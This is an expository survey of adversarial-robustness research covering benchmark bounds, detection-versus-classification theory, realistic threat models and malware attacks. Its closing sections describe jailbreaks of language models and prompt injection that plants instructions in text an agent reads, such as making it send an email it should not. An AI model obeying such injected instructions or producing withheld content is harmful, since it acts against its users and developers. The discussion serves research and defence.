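In April 2026, RobustBench listed 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. It gives each network's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy under any known attack. In this selection, each of the three add-on defences follows the network it was built on:

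| Network | No attack | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Leader, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| Leader with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet, 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| RaWideResNet with MeanSparse | 93.24% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2021 | 92.23% | 66.58% | 66.56% |
| WideResNet-70-16 with a neural ODE | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

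The best figure has risen by almost 30 points since 2018. The leading model is also a much larger network, trained with 300 million additional synthetic images.

MeanSparse replaces values inside the network that are close to their average with that average, which creates flat regions. An attack that used a smooth approximation of this step removed all of MeanSparse's apparent gain on both networks. The neural ODE adds a layer that computes its output by solving a differential equation. When the evaluators added perturbations computed against the network without this layer, accuracy fell by 7 points.

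These results don't prove that the add-ons made the networks less robust. The 73.10% for MeanSparse and the 73.71% for the leader are both upper bounds, so the leader's true robust accuracy could be lower than MeanSparse's. To prove that one network is more robust than another, an evaluator needs a lower bound for the first that exceeds an upper bound for the second.

One listed network, from the work of Zhang, Chen and colleagues on certified training, has such a lower bound. Its certified accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its robust accuracy on the 10,000 test images must lie between these figures, with only 40 images undecided. It is therefore provably more robust than the six defended networks whose best known robust accuracy is below 32.24%, although all six are far more accurate on unperturbed images. The leader has not been proven more robust than this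 network, because its 73.71% is not certified.

For new images from the same distribution, sampling error matters more than those 40 images. With 10,000 test images and an accuracy near 32%, the 95% margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points.

Certificates can also limit how far an evaluation overestimates robust accuracy. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network that had been proved to have at least 93.32% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Accuracy under attack was 96.38% in the original evaluation, and AutoAttack reduced this to 93.96%. Because of the proof, no attack within that budget can lower the figure by more than another 0.64 percentage points.

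For networks without certificates, the best evidence that the bound is close to the truth is agreement between different attacks. On the 2018 network of Mądry and colleagues, Croce and colleagues found that the results of the two strongest attacks on record differed by only 0.03 points. However, attacks that use similar searches may all miss the same adversarial examples.

### The cost in clean accuracy

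Anyone can compute accuracy on unperturbed images exactly for a test set, so it needs no bounds. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) used it to measure how much accuracy models lose when they are made robust. It subtracted the accuracy of ordinary models from that of 186 robust models from four RobustBench rankings.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of ordinary model. Bunzel compared robust models with the best, median and top-ten median results from public leaderboards, the best result up to the year of each robust model, and an ordinary model with the same architecture. This last comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training, but many architectures had no published result for ordinary training, so Bunzel substituted a related architecture for 94 of the 184 matched models. The last column below excludes these proxies. All gaps are averages in percentage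 points.

| Images and budget | Models | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 (30 models) |

On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the gap shrinks by 3.5 points when the proxies are removed, but only ten models remain, so the change may come from which models they are. Proxies can also hide a loss of accuracy. For example, the large WideResNet-70-16 is matched with the smaller WideResNet-40-8, whose accuracy is 95.34%. One robust model in the ℓ2 ranking is 0.40 points more accurate than its match when proxies are included, but every model in that ranking is at least 0.84 points less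 accurate when only exact matches are used.

Even comparing models with the same architecture doesn't fully isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the training recipes differ in other ways. Bunzel uses 96.0% as the accuracy of an ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, while RobustBench lists one at 94.78%. The most accurate robust models were also often trained on millions of synthetic images, which may offset some of the accuracy lost to adversarial training.

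Bunzel ranks models by the AutoAttack column and so names MeanSparse the most robust CIFAR-10 model, at 75.28%, although the adapted attack had already reduced its robust accuracy to 73.10%. This ranking affects the measured gaps in clean accuracy only in the separate averages for the ten most robust models.

The average gap to the best ordinary model on CIFAR-10 also covers very different kinds of defence. The smallest gap is 4.3 points, for a system that combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one. The largest is 54.8 points, for the network whose robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 points. That network classifies only 44.73% of unperturbed images correctly.

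## What unified frameworks add to descriptive surveys

RobustBench compares defences under a few fixed threat models, so most readers turn to a survey for an overview of the whole field. In *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, Serban, Poll and Visser catalogue 28 attacks and 45 defences. For each attack they record whether it is targeted, whether the attacker sees the model's parameters or can only query it, whether the perturbation is noise or a geometric change such as a rotation, and how the search works. They also give up to three stars for strength, complexity, thoroughness of testing and citations. They divide defences into "guards", which screen or clean an input before it reaches the model, and defences "by design", which change the model or its training.

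*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, is much broader. It covers poisoning, theft of private data, and attacks on chatbots and agents as well as adversarial examples. It sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's objectives, capabilities and knowledge.

Both surveys help readers navigate the literature, but their categories are less useful for deciding whether two attacks solve the same problem, which of two attackers knows more, or whether detecting adversarial examples is an alternative to classifying them correctly.

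### Comparing the problems that attacks solve

Serban and colleagues put the Carlini-Wagner attack under "optimization", but they put PGD and the elastic-net attack under "sensitivity analysis", which looks for the inputs that affect the output most. They also remark that all attacks rely on optimisation, so the boundary between these categories is unclear. The elastic-net attack solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ c\,f(x+\delta)+\|\delta\|_2^2+\beta\|\delta\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n$$

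where f is the Carlini-Wagner penalty. If β is zero, this is exactly the Carlini-Wagner problem. PGD solves a different one, because it maximises the loss within a fixed budget. The catalogue therefore separates two attacks with almost the same objective, and groups one of them with an attack that has another.

In *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dreossi and colleagues describe 19 papers by their constraints on admissibility, distance and target behaviour, and group them in a table with only eight rows. Szegedy's attack and the Carlini-Wagner attack share a row because both look for a small perturbation that produces a chosen label. The table also includes the verifier Reluplex, which Serban and colleagues list as a defence even though it solves the attacker's problem.

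The table lists the fast gradient sign method as targeted, though the paper's text correctly describes it as untargeted. It also doesn't record whether an attacker minimises the distance or maximises the effect, so the fast gradient sign method shares a row with Szegedy's attack. Much of the exercise only renames what the original papers already stated. Six of the eight rows have the same admissibility constraint, and Dreossi and colleagues derive no new attack or bound from the common form.

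Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, get more out of theirs. They write attacks at test time and attacks on training data as one problem:

$$\max_{x'\in\Phi(x)}\ A(x',y,\kappa)$$

Here Φ(x) is the set of allowed modifications of x, κ is what the attacker knows, and A measures how well the attack works. At test time, A is the loss of a fixed model at x′. In poisoning, x′ is a training example, and the attacker wants the model trained on it to do badly on other data. If D is the training data and V is a separate set of examples for measuring the damage, the problem becomes

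$$\max_{x'\in\Phi(x)}\ \mathrm{loss}(\theta^*,V)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta^*\in\arg\min_\theta\ \mathrm{loss}\big(\theta,\,D\cup\{(x',y)\}\big)$$

Projected gradient ascent works for both evasion and poisoning attacks, but poisoning is harder because its gradient has to account for how changing the training point x′ changes the trained parameters θ*. Demontis and colleagues used a formulation that covers both attacks to derive a new poisoning attack on logistic regression.

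Asking what the attacker controls also helps catch errors in a survey. Vassilev and colleagues trace test-time attacks to a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li, but that paper is about malicious errors in training examples, so it is an early work on poisoning.

The common form also helps to explain transfer, where an attacker computes a perturbation on one model, the surrogate, and uses it against another, the target. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the input and ĝ the surrogate's. With an ℓ2 budget, the attacker moves a distance ε along ĝ. If the target's loss is roughly linear, it rises by

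$$\varepsilon\,\frac{g\cdot\hat g}{\|\hat g\|_2}\ \le\ \varepsilon\,\|g\|_2$$

Suppose the target's gradient g is (3, 4), which has length 5, and ε is 0.1. An attacker who knows the target can raise its loss by 0.5. An attacker using a surrogate with gradient (4, 3) raises it by 0.48, while a surrogate with gradient (4, −3) gives no increase. The increase therefore depends on the length of the target's gradient and the angle between the two gradients, but not on the length of the surrogate's gradient.

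Demontis and colleagues also identify the irregularity of the surrogate's loss as a factor, which this formula leaves out. On an irregular loss, the search tends to stop at a local optimum that the target doesn't share, so simpler models usually make better surrogates. Experiments on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces supported the analysis for both kinds of attack.

Two formulations can also be equivalent for deciding whether an adversarial example exists and still produce attacks that differ in how well they transfer to another model. Suppose the input is 0.5, the surrogate's boundary is at 0, the target's is at −0.1, and the budget is 1. A minimum-norm attack on the surrogate stops at 0 and fails on the target, while a fixed-budget attack continues to −0.5 and succeeds.

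### Ranking attackers by what they know

Surveys usually call an attacker with full knowledge "white-box" and one with little or none "black-box". Vassilev and colleagues add "gray-box" for everything in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters, or the parameters but not the training data. By that definition, someone who runs PGD on a downloaded model without its training data is a gray-box attacker, although most papers would call this attacker white-box.

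"Black-box" is also ambiguous. In the NIST taxonomy, a black-box attacker can typically query the model. Demontis and colleagues use the term for an attacker who cannot query the model but can collect similar data and train a surrogate, so neither attacker knows everything the other does.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), define an order that can express this. They represent each kind of information as an oracle O, which answers the attacker's queries. In the basic case, O₁ dominates O₂ if some efficient procedure f can work out O₂'s answers from O₁'s:

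$$f(O_1(x))=O_2(x)\quad\text{for every input }x$$

The parameters dominate the model's scores, because an attacker who has the parameters can run the model to get the scores. The scores dominate the predicted label, which is the class with the highest score. The exact architecture dominates a list of possible architectures that includes it. An attacker with only the scores and an attacker with only the architecture are incomparable, because neither kind of knowledge dominates the other.

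There are separate orders for information about the model, the data, the training method and the defence. One attacker knows at least as much as another if this holds in all four. Fenaux and Kerschbaum describe the five attackers that Mądry and colleagues considered as follows:

| Attacker computes perturbations on | Model | Training data | Training method | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The target, with its training loss | Parameters | No | Loss only | No |
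| 2. The target, with a margin-based loss | Parameters | No | No | Yes |
| 3. A separately trained copy | Scores, architecture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. A copy trained on natural images only | Scores, architecture | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5. A network of another design | Possible architectures | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Attacker 3 knows more than attackers 4 and 5. Those two can't be ranked against each other, because only attacker 4 knows the exact architecture and only attacker 5 knows the defence. Attacker 1 doesn't know more than attacker 3, who has the training data, even though most surveys would call attackers 1 and 2 white-box and the rest black-box.

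Filling in such a table takes judgement, just as assigning survey categories does. The table lists attacker 1 as having no knowledge of the defence, but the paper's detailed description of the same attack includes full knowledge of it. Attacker 1 would know more than attacker 2 if it had that knowledge; otherwise the two cannot be ranked by knowledge.

Ordering attackers by what they know extends the rule from Athalye and colleagues that a black-box attack should never beat a white-box one. With the same perturbation set and enough computation, knowing more can never lower an attacker's best achievable success rate. This guarantee does not apply when each attacker knows something the other doesn't.

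The order doesn't measure how much a piece of information is worth. Training data probably adds little for someone who already has the parameters. The definition also compares single answers, not the number of queries each attacker may make, so access to scores dominates access to labels even if the attacker with scores gets ten queries and the one with labels gets a million.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum sorted recent attacks on undefended ImageNet models by the attacker's knowledge. An attack that used only the model's output labels succeeded 99.49% of the time, while attacks that used the parameters succeeded between 95.56% and 100% of the time. Transfer attacks, which had data and the training method but no access to the model, had success rates from 19.14% to 93.48%. Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that transfer may be easier than people thought. The best transfer result supports this for undefended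 models, but none of these transfer attacks had been tested on defended ones. The figures are a poor measure of how much an attacker's knowledge helps, because the attacks used different norms, budgets and target models.

The paper also presents attacks as a game modelled on those in cryptography. The attacker submits an input, a "distinguisher" decides whether it looks adversarial, and the defender classifies the input if it passes. In the PGD example, the distinguisher is the usual ℓ∞ ball, and the attack is unchanged. Cryptographers value such games because they support reductions, which are proofs that anyone who can solve one problem can also solve another. Fenaux and Kerschbaum's theorems about their framework show only that their diagrams of the order are correct.

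### Detection and classification

A reduction exists between detecting adversarial examples and classifying them correctly, though surveys treat the two as different kinds of defence. Serban and colleagues class detectors as guards and recommend them for applications that can tolerate discarding an input. They also report that detectors have worked badly, and give all 12 in their catalogue the lowest mark for strength. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, had examined ten detectors and concluded that detection was much harder than people had believed. This evidence concerns particular detectors, so a better one might still succeed.

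Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a result about all of them. In his definition, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust at distance ε on an input x with class y if it meets two conditions:

- It gives x the label y. Rejecting an unperturbed input counts as an error, so a detector can't succeed by rejecting everything.
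- It either rejects or gives the label y to every input within ε of x.

From any such detector, one can build a classifier that never rejects. Given a possibly perturbed input x̂, it works as follows:

1. If the detector gives x̂ a label, return that label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, search for any input x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that it accepts, and return the label of x′.
3. If there is no such x′, return a random class.

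The theorem states that this classifier is robust at distance ε/2 on every input where the detector is robust at distance ε. To prove it, suppose that the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2, to x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the search in step 2 must succeed, because x itself is an accepted input within ε/2. The search may find some other x′ instead, but by the triangle inequality

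$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le \frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon$$

The detector accepts x′, which is within ε of x, so it must label x′ as y. The proof works for any distance d that satisfies the triangle inequality.

For example, suppose that class A has one point at 0, class B has one at 3, and ε is 2. A detector that answers A below 1, answers B above 2, and rejects everything from 1 to 2 is robust at distance 2 on both points. No classifier can be, because an attacker can move both points to 1.5. The construction gives a classifier that is robust at distance 1. If the attacker moves the first point to 1, the detector rejects it, but every input that the search finds and the detector accepts is labelled A.

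Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one.

A converse theorem turns a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects an input if the classifier's prediction changes anywhere within ε/2 of it, the same kind of rule as in Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack. Suppose an input x is perturbed by at most ε to give x̂, and the detector accepts x̂ with a wrong label. Then the classifier gives that wrong label to everything within ε/2 of x̂, including the midpoint between x and x̂. The midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier is not robust at ε/2 around x.

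The paper states the converse for any metric, but the proof needs a midpoint between inputs. If the only two inputs are 0 and 1, with different classes, a perfect classifier is robust at distance 1/2 because no other input is that close. But no detector can be robust at distance 1, because it would have to label the input 1 correctly and also reject it or give it the class of 0. The usual norms on real-valued inputs don't have this problem.

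Vassilev and colleagues report Tramèr's result as showing that detection is as hard as robust classification. They leave out the factor of two, which gives detection a real advantage, and the running time of the construction. Step 2 searches a ball for an accepted input, which can be as hard as finding an adversarial example. The theorem therefore doesn't provide a practical classifier, and detection may still be easier when computing time is limited.

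Limits that hold for every classifier, regardless of how slowly it runs, carry over to detectors. If every classifier has a robust error of at least β at budget ε, then every detector has a robust error of at least β at budget 2ε. (The paper gives ε/2 here, which doesn't follow from the theorem.) In the earlier example with eight points on a line, every classifier had a robust error of at least 1/8 at a budget of 1, so every detector has a robust error of at least 1/8 at a budget of 2.

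### Using the theorem to check published claims

The construction uses the trained detector as it is and needs no further data. A claim about a detector is therefore also a claim about a classifier at half the budget, and researchers have tested classifiers much more thoroughly. Tramèr compared the claims for 14 published detectors with the best robust classifiers he knew of at the time. Where a paper gave only error rates, he estimated its claim as

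$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \ge\ 1-\text{ordinary error}-\text{false alarms}-\text{missed attacks}$$

One CIFAR-10 detector, for instance, had an ordinary error of 5%, false alarms on up to 20% of natural images and up to 19% missed attacks, which gives at least 56%. The estimate may count some inputs twice, so the actual claims could be even stronger. These are six of the comparisons:

| Images and detector's budget | Claimed for the detector | Best classifier at half the budget |
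|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 30% | 55% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 10/255 | 76% | 30% |

The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than any then known, often by a wide margin. None of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. Most of the papers tested their detectors only against fixed attacks that were not adapted to the detector.

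The comparison doesn't prove these claims false, because the implied classifier may be extremely slow and nobody knows how robust a slow classifier could be. Tramèr is sceptical of them because robustness seems to be limited by data rather than computation. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, yet does far worse on new ones. This argument is reasonable but rests on experience with current methods. Passing the check doesn't show that a claim is true either. The detector in the fourth row passes, although Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues had already broken it with an adaptive attack. The baselines are also several years old, so checking a new detector would need current ones.

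Among defences with proofs, classifiers and detectors have similar robust accuracy when the detector's perturbation budget is twice the classifier's. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier reached 39% at a budget of 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. With both budgets doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%.

### Causes, history and defences without an objective

Stating the formal problem doesn't explain why adversarial examples exist, because the problem is the same whatever causes them. Serban and colleagues collect the competing explanations and the evidence for each. Szegedy's group suggested that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets of the input space, but later work found the pockets to be fairly large. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the nearly linear behaviour of networks. Tanay and Griffin replied that some linear models resist small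 perturbations, and proposed that the decision boundary lies close to the data and is slightly tilted along directions in which the data hardly vary. When Izmailov and colleagues removed features with little variation, robustness barely improved, but removing features with low mutual information, a measure of how informative they are, had a significant effect.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks rely on patterns that predict the class but mean nothing to people. Another hypothesis, that adversarial examples come from a different distribution than natural images, led many researchers to build detectors. Gilmer and colleagues dispute this hypothesis. They found in a synthetic dataset that even a tiny error rate puts most correctly classified points close to a misclassified one. Serban and colleagues concluded in 2020 that none of the explanations had been settled.

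Surveys also show how the field has changed and what researchers have not yet studied. Serban and colleagues observe that before Szegedy's paper, researchers mostly attacked systems with a security function, such as spam filters, whereas later researchers have asked whether any use of machine learning is secure. Their catalogue contains no black-box attack that uses a generative model, a gap that readers can see only when the attacks are listed together.

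Some defences, such as image compression, coarser colours and network designs inspired by biology, have no stated objective to analyse. A survey can still record the resources they need and how they performed in tests. Serban and colleagues report that input transformations need few resources and are easy to adopt, but are not very effective. In 2025, Vassilev and colleagues considered adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification the most promising defences. All three start from an explicit statement of what the attacker may do or what the defence must guarantee.

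## Where the formal problem and the real one differ

A threat model is useful only if it resembles what real attackers do. For images, the model nearly always limits the attacker to a norm ball around the original, as a proxy for the changes that leave the picture looking the same. The ball excludes many such changes, and it can include others that alter what the picture shows.

### What a norm ball leaves out and lets in

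If a 32 × 32 colour picture is black on the left and white on the right, hardly anyone would notice it being shifted one pixel sideways. But the shift changes 96 colour values by 1, so the ℓ∞ norm of the change is 1, about 32 times the usual budget of 8/255. Its ℓ2 norm is 9.8, while no perturbation within that budget has an ℓ2 norm above 1.74. The same problem arises with photographs, although their edges are softer. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) describes an experiment that scaled, rotated and shifted every CIFAR-10 test image. The results looked much the same to people, yet none fell inside the usual norm balls.

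Small perturbations can also change an input's correct label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 of its 784 pixels. A model that still answers 3 is wrong, but the standard evaluation keeps the original label and so counts the answer as correct.

One of the researchers then edited 50 MNIST digits by hand within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. For 88% of them, at least 70% of the people who judged the edited image agreed on a new digit. A network proven to have at least 87% robust accuracy at this budget agreed with people on only 12% of the 50 images. The proof is valid, but it treats the original labels as correct. In the terms used earlier, it bounds corrupted-instance risk, from which we can infer little about error-region risk here because truth proximity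 fails.

A budget of 0.4 is very large, since at 0.5 an attacker can turn every image grey. The problem is smaller at the usual CIFAR-10 budget, but it still exists. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) introduced the network that leads RobustBench with 73.71% robust accuracy. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 adversarial images that this network got wrong. By the study's criterion, 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled class. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network.

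Without the 727 images, the network's accuracy is 79.49%. If people correctly classified every image the network got right, their average accuracy on the full set would be about 90%. Three colleagues are too few to settle the figure, but it is close to the ceiling extrapolated in the same work from training runs of different sizes. A perfect score on this benchmark is therefore probably impossible, and a model that reached one would have to ignore real changes of class.

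A better distance would help, but a perfect one is hard to find. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another. With an aligned distance and one labelled example per class, a classifier could label every input correctly by giving it the class of the nearest example. Finding such a distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification task. However, a defender can state a useful problem with just a set of changes that certainly preserve the class, even if the set is incomplete.

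The set of allowed perturbations need not be a ball. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, let the attacker rotate and shift images, and found that gradient methods could not reliably find the worst case. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) keeps Cohen-style smoothing but adds more noise in the directions where similar images vary most, so the certified region is an ellipsoid. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in one direction and 0.1 in another, and the top class has a probability of 0.9, the certificate extends 0.64 in the first direction and 0.13 in the second. But common variation can change the correct class. One intended use is X-rays in which a lesion grows slightly, and a large enough lesion may call for a different diagnosis.

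Robustness inside the set, whichever set is chosen, guarantees nothing about inputs outside it. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images, each classified differently by two robust ImageNet classifiers, and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. Each of the four classifiers used agreed with people about half the time on the images made to target it. Their average had to be 50%, because each person's choice matched one of the two classifiers and not the other, but one classifier could have done much better than the rest.

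The results for 17 other robust classifiers are more informative because these classifiers played no part in making the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The more robust of them did not agree with people significantly more often.

### Attackers who have no need for subtlety

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, raised a more basic objection. They sorted attackers by what they may submit and looked for a real system to match each kind:

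| The attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change nobody could detect | No convincing case found |
| A given input with any change that keeps its content | Streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks unsuspicious | Passing a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| Anything that carries certain content | Spam, or malware that still works |
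| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone |

The small-perturbation problem is closest to the first row of the table, the only row without an example. More than fifty defence papers had nonetheless assumed an attacker who receives a random image and may change it only slightly. When these papers mentioned a real threat, the attacker usually had an easier option. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, and the car must cope with missing signs anyway.

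An even simpler attacker submits unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. Against the CIFAR-10 networks that Mądry and colleagues compared, this takes about 21 attempts on average after ordinary training (95.2% accuracy) and about 8 after adversarial training (87.3%), so by this measure the defence made the network less secure.

Gilmer and colleagues tested the best MNIST defence of the time against an attacker who must leave the digit readable but may change the background freely. The defence's accuracy fell to zero. Even drawing a random line across the image caused an error after a median of six attempts.

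Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, dissented on how to weigh errors. In his view, it matters whether an attacker can find an error easily and repeat it, and the right trade-off depends on how often attackers appear. The two CIFAR-10 networks show how to calculate this. Suppose a share p of all inputs comes from an attacker who uses 20-step PGD, which leaves accuracies of 3.5% and 45.8%. The two networks are equally accurate overall when

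$$95.2(1-p)+3.5p = 87.3(1-p)+45.8p$$

which gives p ≈ 0.16. Adversarial training is the better choice only if more than about 16% of inputs come from this attacker, assuming that all errors cost the same.

Another reply is that robustness in the ball is necessary though not sufficient, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put it in *Position*. The reasoning is that a real attacker can make small changes as well as large ones:

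$$\Delta_{\text{ball}}\subseteq\Delta_{\text{real}}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{robust accuracy on }\Delta_{\text{real}}\ \le\ \text{robust accuracy on }\Delta_{\text{ball}}$$

A failure in the ball is a real failure when the budget is small enough to preserve the class and the attacker can make every change in the ball. An attacker who uploads an image file can set each pixel freely, but one who puts stickers on a road sign cannot. When both conditions hold, studying the ball makes sense as a first step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant the ball problem as a toy problem whose solution might carry over to harder ones. By 2018, according to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions did not seem to carry over.

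### Programs and their features

With malware, the attacker's set can be too large rather than too small. A malware detector classifies a feature vector computed from the program, for instance a list of the permissions and functions the program uses. An attack on the features may produce a combination that no working program has.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, therefore let the attacker choose changes to the object itself. Let z be the original program, φ the function that computes its features, and T a sequence of transformations. If f is negative exactly when the detector gives the class that the attacker wants, the problem is

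$$\min_{T}\ f\big(\varphi(T(z))\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad T(z)\ \text{meeting four constraints}$$

| Constraint | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The attacker can carry out the change | Adding code but not removing it |
| Preserved semantics | The new object passes the same tests as the old one | The malware still does its work |
| Plausibility | A person who inspects the object finds it realistic | Source code looks handwritten |
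| Robustness to preprocessing | Ordinary filters leave the object unchanged | No dead code that a clean-up tool would delete |

Together they replace the admissibility and distance constraints of the general definition. Only the first resembles a set that an optimiser could project onto. The second relies on a finite list of tests, because no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs do the same thing. The third may need human judges.

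The function φ usually has no inverse and no gradient, so the attacker cannot simply compute a feature change δ and convert it into a program. Meeting the constraints also tends to change other features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these changes side-effect features, η, so the final vector is x + δ + η. Suppose a detector adds up weights and flags any program with a positive score. A malicious app scores 1.5, and adding a harmless function would lower this by 2, to −0.5. If that function works only with a permission that adds 0.8, the modified app scores 0.3 and the detector still flags it. Side effects can also help the attacker, as they would here if the permission had a negative weight.

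They proved that a successful attack on the object exists only if one exists in feature space, provided that the feature-space constraints allow everything the real transformations can produce. If a complete solver finds no feature-space attack, the detector is therefore safe, but finding one doesn't prove that a real attack exists. This is the reverse of the situation with images, where robustness in the ball was necessary but not sufficient. The guarantee disappears if the verifier also limits the number of changed features, because malware authors face no such limit.

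A second theorem says that a real attack is possible if a feature-space attack exists and every allowed feature vector can be produced exactly by some valid transformation. This condition is stronger than necessary, since one reachable vector on the wrong side of the boundary is enough. In practice, Pierazzi and colleagues evaded an Android malware detector and a hardened version of it by adding code from harmless apps, usually within minutes per app. The hardened version spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker must change more features, but this helps less when the attacker has no reason to limit changes.

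### Language models and the missing definitions

A language model's input and output are both text of any length. Rando and colleagues argue that this makes attacks harder to define, find and evaluate. Their main example is the jailbreak, an input that makes a model produce content its developer trained it to withhold.

Attacks on language models have no formal definition of success. A classifier's answer can be checked against a label, but nobody has a formula for whether a language model's output is harmful. Researchers often use another language model as the judge, and it makes mistakes. A defence that filters outputs in much the same way as the judge can score almost perfectly while letting through the harmful outputs that the judge misses.

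The input set also has no natural bound when a model should never produce certain content, because there is no original input to stay close to. Image classifiers need a bound because the right answer depends on the input, so replacing a cat with a dog should change the label. The requirement can still be stated formally. "For every input, the output is safe" is already a standard verification question and one of the rows in Wurm's table, but the definition of "safe" is missing. A condition on single outputs might not suffice, because several answers can be harmful together when each is harmless alone.

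Finally, the search is discrete. Text consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), and an attack can't move a token a short distance along a gradient. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of length 20. Rando and colleagues cite 2024 work in which people found successful attacks that automated searches missed. An automated attack's failure is therefore even weaker evidence of robustness for text than for images.

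Some of the formalism survives these difficulties:

| Part of the formalism | Status for language models |
|---|---|
| "There is" for an attack, "for every" for a guarantee | Carries over unchanged |
| Attacks and proofs as bounds from opposite sides | Carries over, but the bounds are looser |
| The set of allowed inputs | Needs a new definition, or contains all texts |
| The condition for success | Needs a new definition |
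| Norms, projections and distance-based certificates | Do not apply directly to text |

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, made a similar diagnosis and proposed a remedy. They write robustness as the largest change in output that any allowed input can cause:

$$\delta^*(x)=\max_{\tilde x\in C(x)}\ d_{\text{out}}\big(f(x),f(\tilde x)\big)$$

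Here C(x) is the set of allowed inputs and d_out measures how much two outputs differ. For a classifier, d_out is 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match. A language model gives a probability distribution over possible responses, and no known formula measures how much two such distributions differ in meaning.

The unlimited-budget check, which exposes faulty attacks on image classifiers, does not work for language models. Even an unlimited automated search may fail against a language model, and the evaluator cannot tell whether the model is robust or the search is poor.

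They propose studying narrow problems with a measurable answer. One is to test only for slurs, which a program can detect far more easily than harm in general. Another is to train a model to withhold a key unless the input contains a fixed secret text. As with SoundnessBench, the evaluator then knows that a successful input exists, so any failed search is the solver's fault.

Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that progress on such problems may not protect real systems, which surround the model with filters and monitoring. Norm balls are a clear precedent for this worry. Even so, Rando and colleagues also favour well-defined sub-problems when the aim is scientific understanding, though they accept vaguer ones when the aim is to demonstrate a serious danger in a deployed system.

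### Checkable properties for agents

A successful attack is easier to define for agents, which are language models that call tools such as email. The main threat to agents is prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text that the agent reads. An evaluator can check whether the agent sent an email it should not have sent, whereas deciding whether a response is harmful requires judgement.

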